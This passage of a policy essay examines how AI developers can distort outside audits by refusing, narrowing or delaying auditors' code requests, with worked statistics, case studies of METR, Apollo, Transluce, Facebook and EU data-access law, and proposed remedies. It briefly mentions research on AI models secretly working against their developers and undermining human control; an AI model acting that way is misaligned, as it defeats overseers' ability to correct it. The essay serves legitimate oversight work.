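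A court can punish a company that it catches monitoring searches. Outside a lawsuit, an auditor would need a contract that forbids the developer to monitor searches and sets a penalty large enough to deter it. The developer would have to sign the contract before learning what the auditor wanted to search for.

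## Refusals and how they distort audit results

Unless a contract prevents it, a developer can read a request and refuse it. Each refusal leaves the auditor with one fewer answer. If the developer mostly refuses requests whose answers would embarrass it, the remaining answers will also make it look better than it is.

### Ways to refuse

The plainest refusal is a denial. PySyft records it, so the auditor at least knows where things stand.

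A narrowed request is harder to spot than a refused one. An auditor who asks for a year of chat logs from every product might get one month from one product. The request counts as approved because the code runs, but the developer has picked the month.

A developer can also approve a request on conditions, such as the right to choose which of the auditor's staff take part or a ban on publishing some results. If the auditor rejects the conditions and withdraws, the developer can truthfully say that it never refused the request.

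A developer can also block a request by not responding to it. A PySyft request stays "pending" until somebody on the developer's side acts, and the auditor can't tell whether the developer is reluctant or busy. A company can also drop out of a whole project without explanation. Beers and Toner list Twitter as a partner in the Christchurch Call pilots, alongside Dailymotion and LinkedIn, but Wagh and colleagues describe results from only the other two. Twitter changed owners and lost much of its staff around that time, so the explanation may be innocent, but the results alone don't show what happened.

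A developer that hosts the enclave can switch it off during an approved run, and the auditor may not be able to tell the shutdown from a crash.

### How refusals change the numbers

Suppose auditors send one developer 100 requests, 20 of which would reveal a violation of its safety rules. The developer refuses 16 of those 20 (80%) and 8 of the other 80 (10%). Of the 76 requests that run, 4 reveal a violation, or about 5%, although the rate across all 100 is 20%. Two thirds of the refused requests (16 of 24) would have revealed a violation.

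In general, if a is the share of violation-revealing requests that the developer refuses, and b is the share of the others that it refuses, then

observed odds = true odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Here the true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.2/0.9 gives 0.056, which corresponds to a rate of 5.3%. If a and b are equal, the fraction is 1 and the published rate is about right however many requests the developer refuses, although more refusals leave auditors with fewer results.

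A developer can choose precisely which requests to refuse if it sees the answers before it decides. If it has to guess the answers from the code, its refusals will be less accurate, but they can still distort the results. Suppose 20 of 100 requests would reveal a violation. The developer might refuse 40% of those 20 and 20% of the other 80, which is 24 refusals in total. Of the 76 requests it answers, 12 would reveal a violation, so the published violation rate would be about 16% instead of 20%.

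Narrowing a request can distort an audit as much as refusing it, but it isn't recorded as a refusal. If a developer refuses 4 of the 20 requests that would produce damaging findings and narrows another 12 until they no longer find anything, the audit loses the findings from 16 requests while the record shows only 4 refusals. The same findings can be lost with no refusals at all if auditors expect the developer to refuse those 16 requests and, wanting to stay on good terms with it, never send them.

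| What happens to the 100 requests | Requests that run | Share that reveal a violation | Refusals on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer approves everything | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| The developer refuses 24 at random | 76 | 20% | 24 |
| The developer refuses 24 after guessing the answers | 76 | 16% | 24 |
| The developer refuses 24, mostly the damaging ones | 76 | 5% | 24 |
| The developer refuses 12 and narrows 12 | 88 | 5% | 12 |
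| Auditors hold back 16 and the developer refuses 8 | 76 | 5% | 8 |

The developer in the last row has the best record of those that refuse any requests. It refused 8 of 84, and none of the 8 would have revealed a violation.

All these rates are invented. Nobody has measured how selectively AI developers refuse auditors' code, and measuring this would be hard without running the refused code.

### When a refusal gives the developer away

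The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that people should treat silence as bad news. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. If the seller proves nothing, buyers should assume the worst, because a seller with a better product would have proved it.

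In a simple example, ten developers have models that give dangerous answers 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10% of the time. Each knows its own rate, and an audit would prove it. At first, the public assumes that any developer that refuses an audit has the average rate of 5.5%, so the five developers with rates of 1% to 5% gain by accepting one. The other five average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% now gain by accepting too. The remaining three average 9%, so the developer at 8% accepts. The last two average 9.5%, so the one at 9% also accepts. Only the developer at 10% still refuses, and the public can infer its rate from the refusal.

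The same reasoning applies to single requests. In the example with 100 requests, someone who knew the developer's habits would initially give a request a 20% chance of revealing a violation, and should raise that to 67% on learning that the developer had refused it. If enough people reasoned this way, refusing would protect the developer much less.

They can't reason this way if they never hear about the refusal. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 on the risk that AI agents inside companies could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left this way, METR would have had no duty to mention it, so the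 list of participants may be incomplete. METR disclosed this option itself, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation when the developer also refuses requests for innocent reasons. Suppose an auditor makes 100 requests, 20 of which would reveal a violation. The developer refuses 80% of those 20, and because its security team is nervous, it also refuses 60% of the harmless ones. Of the 64 requests it refuses, 16 would have revealed a violation, so a refusal raises the chance of a violation only from 20% to 25%.

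Many developers' security teams are probably nervous about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) finds that the security risks of such access are poorly mapped and that developers restrict access because of these risks. Google supported the project, and developers benefit from that explanation, but the threats described earlier make it believable.

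A developer with something to hide could exploit this by refusing many harmless requests too, so that its refusals look innocent. But fewer clean results would then come out, which would make the audit look worse if someone publishes the violation rate. In the last example, only 36 requests run and 4 of them reveal a violation, so the published rate rises from 5% to 11%.

Refusals also provide no information about requests that auditors avoid making. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its decisions in the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. Those decisions were about what to publish, but an auditor worried about its relationships with companies also has a reason to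 drop its most pointed requests.

Even when people know that someone is withholding information, they may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player saw a secret number and could show it or keep quiet. The other guessed the number, and the first player earned more if the guess was high. When the first player kept quiet, the guesses were too high on average. Regulators and journalists who follow one company for years might do better than these players, but most of the public doesn't follow audits that closely.

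### The Facebook election studies

The best-known example of a company working with outside researchers on sensitive questions is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta worked with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose. The researchers found no significant effect on how polarized those users were.

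Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project from the inside as its rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), published in *Science* alongside the first papers, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he argued that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics were independent only with Meta's permission. The company held the data and could limit what they studied.

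The academics' answer is that, under the terms described in their papers, they had the final say over the analysis and the text, registered their plans in advance and took no pay from Meta. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings.

These are strong protections, especially registering the plans, which makes it hard to drop a result after seeing it. But they protect only the studies that went ahead. In the example with 100 requests, terms like these would make the 76 results more trustworthy but reveal nothing about the other 24. So Wagner and the academics can both be right. To judge how much Meta's permission mattered, a reader would need a list of the studies Meta declined and those the academics wanted but didn't bother to propose.

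### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The agreements concern what the evaluators may study and publish, not which programs they may run, but they raise the same problem.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reported the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require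 redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories announced in October. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could list the important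 evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

The arrangement also did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic could have blocked that finding, its publication suggests that the company did not want only praise.

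OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

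Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, describes the terms of its access to OpenAI's systems in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot gives Transluce six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which is unusually good protection against secret refusals.

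Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If the internal model behaved worse than the released ones, the public report would contain only the better results. OpenAI's reasons may be commercial, but readers would see the same results as if it had refused only the tests of unreleased models. Transluce's full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.

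Apollo Research looks for AI models that secretly work against their developers. According to its announcement, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

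Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. They would examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

By early December the two sides disagreed about how much of this the agreement covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees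 the terms of such contracts.

If Meinke is right, OpenAI has narrowed the audit without refusing it. EconoTimes reports that researchers at another group, Nightingale, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. An inconclusive report would probably hurt OpenAI less than a negative one. But Apollo's right to describe the limits has already had some effect, since the public heard about the dispute during the pilot.

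### Making refusals easier to judge

A developer and an auditor could agree before an audit on a closed list of grounds for refusal. The developer might be allowed to refuse a request that would expose an identifiable person, reveal a trade secret, break a law or create a security risk that the sandbox doesn't remove. It could not refuse for any other reason, including embarrassment. Apollo's terms already contain a rule like this for redactions.

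Such a list is only as strict as its broadest entry. Keeping valuable information from competitors is a legitimate reason, and it was enough to remove most of METR's best evidence. To keep the trade-secret entry from covering everything, the developer could write down its secrets before the audit and give the auditor a hash of the document. If it later refused a request to protect a trade secret, it would have to show the relevant part of the document to someone both sides trust. The hash would prove that the developer hadn't added the secret after reading the code.

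The developer should also give written reasons for each refusal. A useful reason would state the ground for refusal, identify the line of code or the result that causes the problem, and describe the smallest change that would fix it. For example, if a group contains only three users, the auditor can combine it with another group and resubmit.

Someone outside the company has to check the developer's reasons for refusing code, or the developer could write whatever it liked. METR (2026) did this kind of check for redactions in Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report, then assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons justified it. An independent panel could check refusals just as directly, by reading the refused code and the developer's reason without running anything.

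The third part of the remedy is a public count that includes refusals. If 76 requests were completed, 4 of them revealed violations, and 24 requests were refused, then between 4 and 28 of the original 100 would have revealed a violation. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on guessing the developer's motives, and it includes the true figure of 20. Someone who saw only the published 5% would have no reason to suspect a figure that high.

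The count has to include more than outright denials. If the developer that refused 12 requests and narrowed 12 reported only the refusals, the range would appear to be 4 to 16, which excludes the true figure. If it also reported the 12 narrowed requests, the range would return to 4 to 28. The developer should therefore publish how many requests it approved as written, approved after changes, refused, left unanswered past a deadline, and stopped while they were running.

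The number of refusals can also make a developer look more obstructive than it is. An auditor who wanted to embarrass a developer could send dozens of unreasonable requests and publicize the refusals. Publishing the ground for each refusal would help, as would having an outside party check whether it applied.

A count of refusals doesn't include requests that auditors never sent. To record these, an auditor could list every question it wants to ask before negotiations start and publish a hash of the list. After the audit, it would release the list and explain what happened to each question. It could leave out anything that would expose a source.

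### Laws that require access

All of these measures depend on the developer agreeing to them, unless a law requires access. The European Union's AI Act requires it for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. If a developer doesn't provide access, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

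This legal duty doesn't extend to every auditor or every question. Only the Commission can use the power, and only to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it, so the developer still learns something about what the Commission suspects. Article 92 refers to access to the model, so a search of training data or chat logs, like the ones for the three books or the advice about medicine, might have to rely on the Commission's separate power to demand documents and information.

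In Illinois, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a requirement to have an audit doesn't by itself require a developer to answer every question in it. If a developer can choose its auditor, it can also avoid a difficult question by hiring a firm that is unlikely to ask it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

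Beers and Toner point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for the largest platforms. The US bill would not cover AI developers as such, but a law like it could, and a company could then no longer turn down an approved project just because it was reluctant to take part.

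## Delay and time-limited review

If a developer never answers a request, the request isn't counted as a refusal, so the auditor has nothing to publish. If the developer replaces the model before answering, the answer may no longer matter much.

Evidence can also disappear during the wait. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe recording what Instagram and TikTok showed test accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then looking for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Chat logs could also disappear if a developer routinely deletes old ones and isn't required to keep those under audit.

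A developer with something to hide can gain by reviewing an auditor's code slowly. But most slow reviews probably have more ordinary causes, and a rule against stalling has to be fair to developers who are slow for those reasons too.

### Why reviews take so long

After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues identified legal agreements as one of two bottlenecks. These agreements are slow partly because so many people have to approve them. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, advise anyone applying for platform data under EU law to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and information security staff from the start. Researchers from two universities also need a contract between the universities and an understanding of who is liable if data leaks. An AI developer presumably has to involve a similar range of people.

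Code review, the other bottleneck, is slow because the few engineers who know the developer's secrets also have to work on its products. The material is also hard to understand. Participants in the 2024 test with Anthropic told Trask and colleagues that they would have liked simpler summaries of what the enclave guaranteed.

Earlier design research behind OpenMined's enclave work reached a similar conclusion. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by someone who led work on OpenMined's PyGrid platform, draws on interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. Collaborations struggled even when the enclave's protections worked as intended, because governance was burdensome, people were unsure how the rules would apply, and they found the security guarantees hard to interpret. The study offers impressions rather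 than measurements, but they are consistent with the 2024 test, in which agreeing on the computation took far longer than running it.

One of the study's prototypes was a page that shows an auditor the progress of a request. This would be useful because PySyft marks a request as "pending" whether nobody has opened it or an engineer has already read it and sent it to the lawyers.

Even a detailed record wouldn't prove why a developer delayed a review. If a developer answers routine requests in two days and requests about dangerous medical advice in fifteen, it may be stalling or taking more care with logs about people's health. A time limit avoids this dispute because it applies whatever the reason for the delay.

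### Twelve questions in a row

Twelve rounds of review take 5.6 hours at 28 minutes each, as in the 2024 test, but 36 working days, or more than seven weeks, at three working days each. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, so an auditor there would have time for only ten rounds at the slower pace. An audit that has to finish before a model's release could easily miss that deadline.

Auditors need several rounds because they use each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a developer has five products, and an auditor wants to find where a chatbot's bad medical advice is concentrated. The auditor asks for the rate in each product, then for the worst product's rate in each of twelve months, and then for the worst month's rate in each of four age bands. The three requests return 5 + 12 + 4 = 21 numbers and take nine working days.

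An auditor who can't wait nine days could ask for every combination at once. That takes one round of three days and returns 5 × 12 × 4 = 240 numbers. If the logs cover 24,000 users, each counted in one combination and spread evenly, the single request releases figures for 240 groups of 100 people, while the step-by-step search releases figures for only four groups of that size.

Answering a large request reveals far more about the developer's business and users than answering a small one, so a large request takes longer to review and gives the developer better grounds to refuse. A developer that wants to disclose as little as possible therefore has its own reason to answer small requests quickly.

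### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook agreed to let independent academics study its effect on elections. It had just been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to choose the researchers, and Facebook gave up any right to approve their findings before publication.

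The first researchers received grants in April 2019 but still didn't have the main dataset. In August the foundations funding the research gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver it, but Facebook did not provide all of it by then. In December the project's European advisers complained publicly. Facebook released the dataset, which covered about 38 million web links shared on its platform, on February 13, 2020. King and Persily wrote that the work had taken twenty months instead of the two they had expected. By then the 2018 US midterms and the 2019 European elections were over.

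Facebook never refused to share the data, and it had plausible reasons for being slow. The Cambridge Analytica data had come from an outside academic's app, and the company had to work out how to apply differential privacy to an enormous dataset. But the researchers would have waited just as long if Facebook had been stalling. The wait also didn't ensure that the data was complete. In September 2021, Facebook told researchers that an error had omitted about half of its US users from the data.

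### The timetable in the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act was meant to legally require the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country decides, and for most of the largest platforms that country is Ireland.

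If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline for providing access. The company can't simply decline, but according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing access. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

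The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) fills in the details. Commercial considerations may change how a company provides access but should not lead automatically to a refusal. The regulator can ask either side for more information while it considers an amendment, but this doesn't extend its deadline. If the information doesn't come, it decides on what it has. The regulation also adds mediation for a company that disagrees with the decision:

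| Step | Who has to act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to send a reasoned request | Regulator | 80 working days |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the researcher waits about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays or a court case. Mediation gives the company another hearing but not a veto. The company pays for the mediation, the regulator can decline to take part, and if the two sides don't agree, the regulator's decision stands.

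The law treats a company's delay differently from a regulator's. If the company does nothing for 15 days, the request stands as written, and the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) requires the company to provide access under Irish law. If the regulator needs more than 80 working days, it only has to give reasons and set a new date, and the researcher gets nothing automatically.

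### The first year of Article 40

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, for TikTok data on how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria on February 19, 2026, after around 80 working days. One reason was that the team's proof of university employment wasn't in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame because they applied before regulators had published much of their guidance.

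By May 19, 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that none had yet led to access. As of September 16, regulators had still approved no applications, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with researchers.

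After nearly eleven months, the strict time limits on companies had barely been tested, because every application was still with a regulator or had failed there. That is a poor result for researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether a 15-day limit would make a reluctant company comply.

The route for public data offers better evidence of what companies do because companies review those applications themselves. The law requires access "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The nonprofit Democracy Reporting International wrote in *Access Granted* that it applied to X on April 17, 2024, and had received neither access nor a conclusive answer by August. *Access Granted* cites an average response time of 1.5 months across platforms.

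The Commission's investigation of X found problems much more serious than delay. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no defined process for the first five months and approved nobody in that time. It had three employees working on applications, all part-time. X sometimes didn't reply to applicants until they followed up, but gave them two weeks to answer its own questions. It often asked for more information on one point, then rejected the application on another. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.

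In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's corrective plan, which includes much faster processing, although a board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate". X has six months to carry it out, so researchers may wait until early 2027 for a working process, even though X's duty to them took effect in 2023. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

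A fixed time limit would probably have simplified the case against X. To show "undue delay", the Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts. With a limit of, say, 20 working days, it could have shown most of the delays from a list of dates.

Article 40 now applies directly to an AI developer, OpenAI. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health, will be able to apply for OpenAI's internal data on ChatGPT.

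### A clock for audit code

Audit code needs much shorter time limits than Article 40 provides, because auditors ask questions in sequence. The developer should commit to its model and logs before the first request. The legal agreement should also be in place by then, so that lawyers don't have to approve each request.

The time limit should start when a request is complete, and software rather than the developer should determine whether it is. PySyft could be extended to check that a request includes a purpose, the code, its rules and a list of the packages it needs, and that the code runs on the mock. Both sides would then see the deadline. The Commission already gives a deadline for ordinary document requests. In *Decision to impose fine on X*, McNamee (2026) asked for a copy of that decision on January 7, and the acknowledgment gave January 28 as the end of the 15-working-day limit.

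Reasonable starting limits would be five working days to review a new program and one to review a revision of an approved program, since reviewers could concentrate on the lines that had changed. An auditor who sent one new program and eleven revisions would wait at most 16 working days in total, compared with 36 if every review had a three-day limit.

The developer will sometimes have a real question about the code. Under Article 40, such questions don't extend the deadline. This prevents a regulator from using them to gain time, but an auditor could exploit the same rule by waiting until the last afternoon to answer. For audit code, it would be fairer to pause the review period only while the auditor prepares an answer. In a five-day review, if the developer asks after two days and the auditor takes four to reply, the developer still has three days left.

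X's habit of asking about one point and rejecting on another suggests that the developer should also have to send all its questions together, and should not be able to refuse later on a ground it could have raised then. A serious security incident could justify another pause, with a fixed maximum length and an entry in the record. A busy week or a reviewer's vacation should not, because the developer can plan for those.

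### What happens when the time runs out

Automatic approval would be the strongest rule because a developer would gain nothing by ignoring a request, and the auditor wouldn't need anyone else's help. Regulators accept this kind of rule even in dangerous fields. In the United States, a drug company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders it to wait.

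The objection to approving code automatically when the review period ends is that the developer's computer would run code that nobody on its side had read. Someone who had stolen an auditor's password could submit a program before a long holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. The developer couldn't undo a leak by stopping the program, whereas a drug regulator can limit the harm from a trial that goes wrong by halting it.

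Supporters of automatic approval can reply that the sandbox, the limit on output and the list of approved functions work even if nobody reads the code. With those in place, twelve programs that each returned one count from 200,000 documents could leak about 211 bits, or 26 bytes, which is far too little to steal a model.

Automatic approval is hard to defend for a new program, because an auditor could use its output to steal a short password or a secret total. It is easier to defend for a revision that changes only a few values within limits the developer has already accepted, such as the month in a search that may cover any month of the year. Even then, the developer and auditor should cap the number of results that can be released without anyone reading them.

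Automatic approval would also encourage a developer to refuse everything on the last day. An explicit refusal is still better for the auditor than silence, because it is on record and the developer has to give a reason that someone can check.

Under automatic referral, a request that the developer hasn't decided on by the deadline goes to a third party, who reads the code and decides. This avoids running unread code, and it gives the developer a good reason to be on time, because a late developer loses control of the decision. However, somebody has to pay for a reviewer who can act at short notice and knows enough about the developer's secrets to protect them.

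Referral to a third party can fail if the third party is slow. Under Article 40, an independent authority makes the decision, but in the first year applicants spent months waiting for the authority instead of the company. A third party therefore needs its own deadline, perhaps three working days, and enough staff to meet it.

The mildest rule is to record that the developer failed to respond. This creates no security risk and takes almost no effort, but it leaves the auditor without an answer, and a developer may not mind a bad record if nobody acts on it. For example, researchers had complained about the platform X for a long time before the European Commission fined it.

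A record of late reviews would deter delay more if each late day had a consequence for the developer. The developer could be required to extend the auditor's access by one day for each day its review was late. If the audit must finish before a release, the developer could also be required to postpone the release or announce that it was releasing the model with the audit incomplete. These rules would give a developer in a hurry a reason to assign more reviewers.

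The three rules work best together. Small revisions to approved code would run automatically, new programs would go to the third party, and every missed deadline would be recorded. If the third party was also late, the auditor's access would be extended until the third party decided.

### Too many requests

Auditors can abuse a time limit too. If a developer can review 10 programs a week and an auditor sends 50, 40 will miss a five-day deadline. The auditor could then blame the developer for the delay or, under automatic approval, run 40 programs the developer hasn't reviewed.

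Regulators expected a large number of applications under Article 40. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports on an Irish survey in which 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications in the first twelve months. Only 49 had arrived across the EU after nearly seven months, probably because each application takes so much work. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that every weak application still makes other researchers wait longer in the queue.

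Audit code is much easier to produce than a legal application, so the risk is greater. The developer and auditors can limit it by agreeing in advance how many requests the developer will review each week. If the developer agrees to review ten a week and has one week to review each, up to ten requests can be open at a time. Any others wait in a queue, in an order the auditor chooses, and the week for each begins when a place becomes free. If each auditor has a separate share of the ten places, an auditor who sends careless requests delays only their own audit.

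The developer could still abuse this arrangement by agreeing to review very few requests. At one request a week, twelve questions would take twelve weeks even if the developer met every deadline. Before signing, the auditor should work out how many rounds the audit needs and insist on reviews frequent enough to finish them while the results can still affect the release.

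## Handing the decision to a neutral reviewer

The auditor and developer could send every request to a neutral reviewer from the start, rather than only after the developer misses a deadline, so that the developer never reads the auditor's code. The reviewer would read the code, work out what the result could reveal, and tell the developer only what it needs to know.

For the medicine request, the developer might receive a short notice that one program will run once on the committed chat logs, inside the sandbox, and return a yes-or-no answer that won't identify a user or reveal anything on the developer's list of secrets. The notice would leave out the dates, the age group, the name "brief_b" and the phrase about tablets.

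To write that notice, the reviewer needs the list of secrets the developer drew up before the audit and an explanation of what the logs record. The reviewer should ask about every column, because a question about ages alone would reveal that the auditor is interested in ages. The reviewer also has to catch the mistakes that the developer's engineers would have noticed, which probably means reading a few hundred real replies.

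A neutral reviewer knows the developer's secrets and the auditor's suspicions, so both sides will care a great deal about who chooses and pays the reviewer.

### Yale's YODA Project

Drug companies have been giving up this kind of decision for years. They hold patient-level data from their clinical trials, which outside researchers want to check or reuse. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson, one of the largest of these companies, announced that the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project would make the final decision on every request for its trial data, and that Yale would appoint an outside panel to help with some of them.

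*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Several clinical researchers at YODA review each proposal without knowing who wrote it or who is funding it. Johnson & Johnson also reads the proposal with the names removed. It can say whether the data exists, whether it can anonymize the data, and whether its own staff are already doing the same analysis, but it can't reject the proposal. YODA publishes both reviews. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023), the company has no say over publication either.

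By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, and the other ten were awaiting revision, withdrawn or closed. Of the 100 requests, 36 had needed revision. By January 2025, YODA had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025).

A reviewer who never rejects a proposal may not be reviewing carefully, and several of Ross's coauthors worked for the companies involved. But a company that had captured a reviewer would want that reviewer to be strict with researchers. Independent panels elsewhere do turn down proposals. On a similar platform shared by several drug companies, the panel had approved 484 proposals and rejected or sent back 91 by April 2024.

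The company's comments also show how a developer could point out mistakes without having a veto. One researcher wanted to study why patients had failed the screening for certain cancer trials. The company replied that its data didn't include a reason in every case, and the researcher went ahead anyway.

Johnson & Johnson kept more influence over which trials were available. Researchers had asked about 207 trials, and 83 were unavailable. Many were too recent or outside the agreement, and for 11 a partner company hadn't agreed to share. An AI developer could likewise give up every decision about code but still choose which logs the code can access. The audit agreement should therefore name the assets, such as all chat logs from the past year, before the reviewer starts work.

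*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) allows a rough comparison between independent and company decisions. The researchers sought data from 62 trials that had supported drug approvals in Europe, to redo the main analyses, and received data from ten. YODA released data from all three trials they requested from it. Pfizer refused a request made through another platform, Vivli, saying it had insufficient scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed and accepted the research plan.

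One refusal is weak evidence, but a company has more reason to object to a check of its published results than to most other requests. Siebert and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of people who run trials would share data for a study that pools several trials, but only 73% would for a re-analysis.

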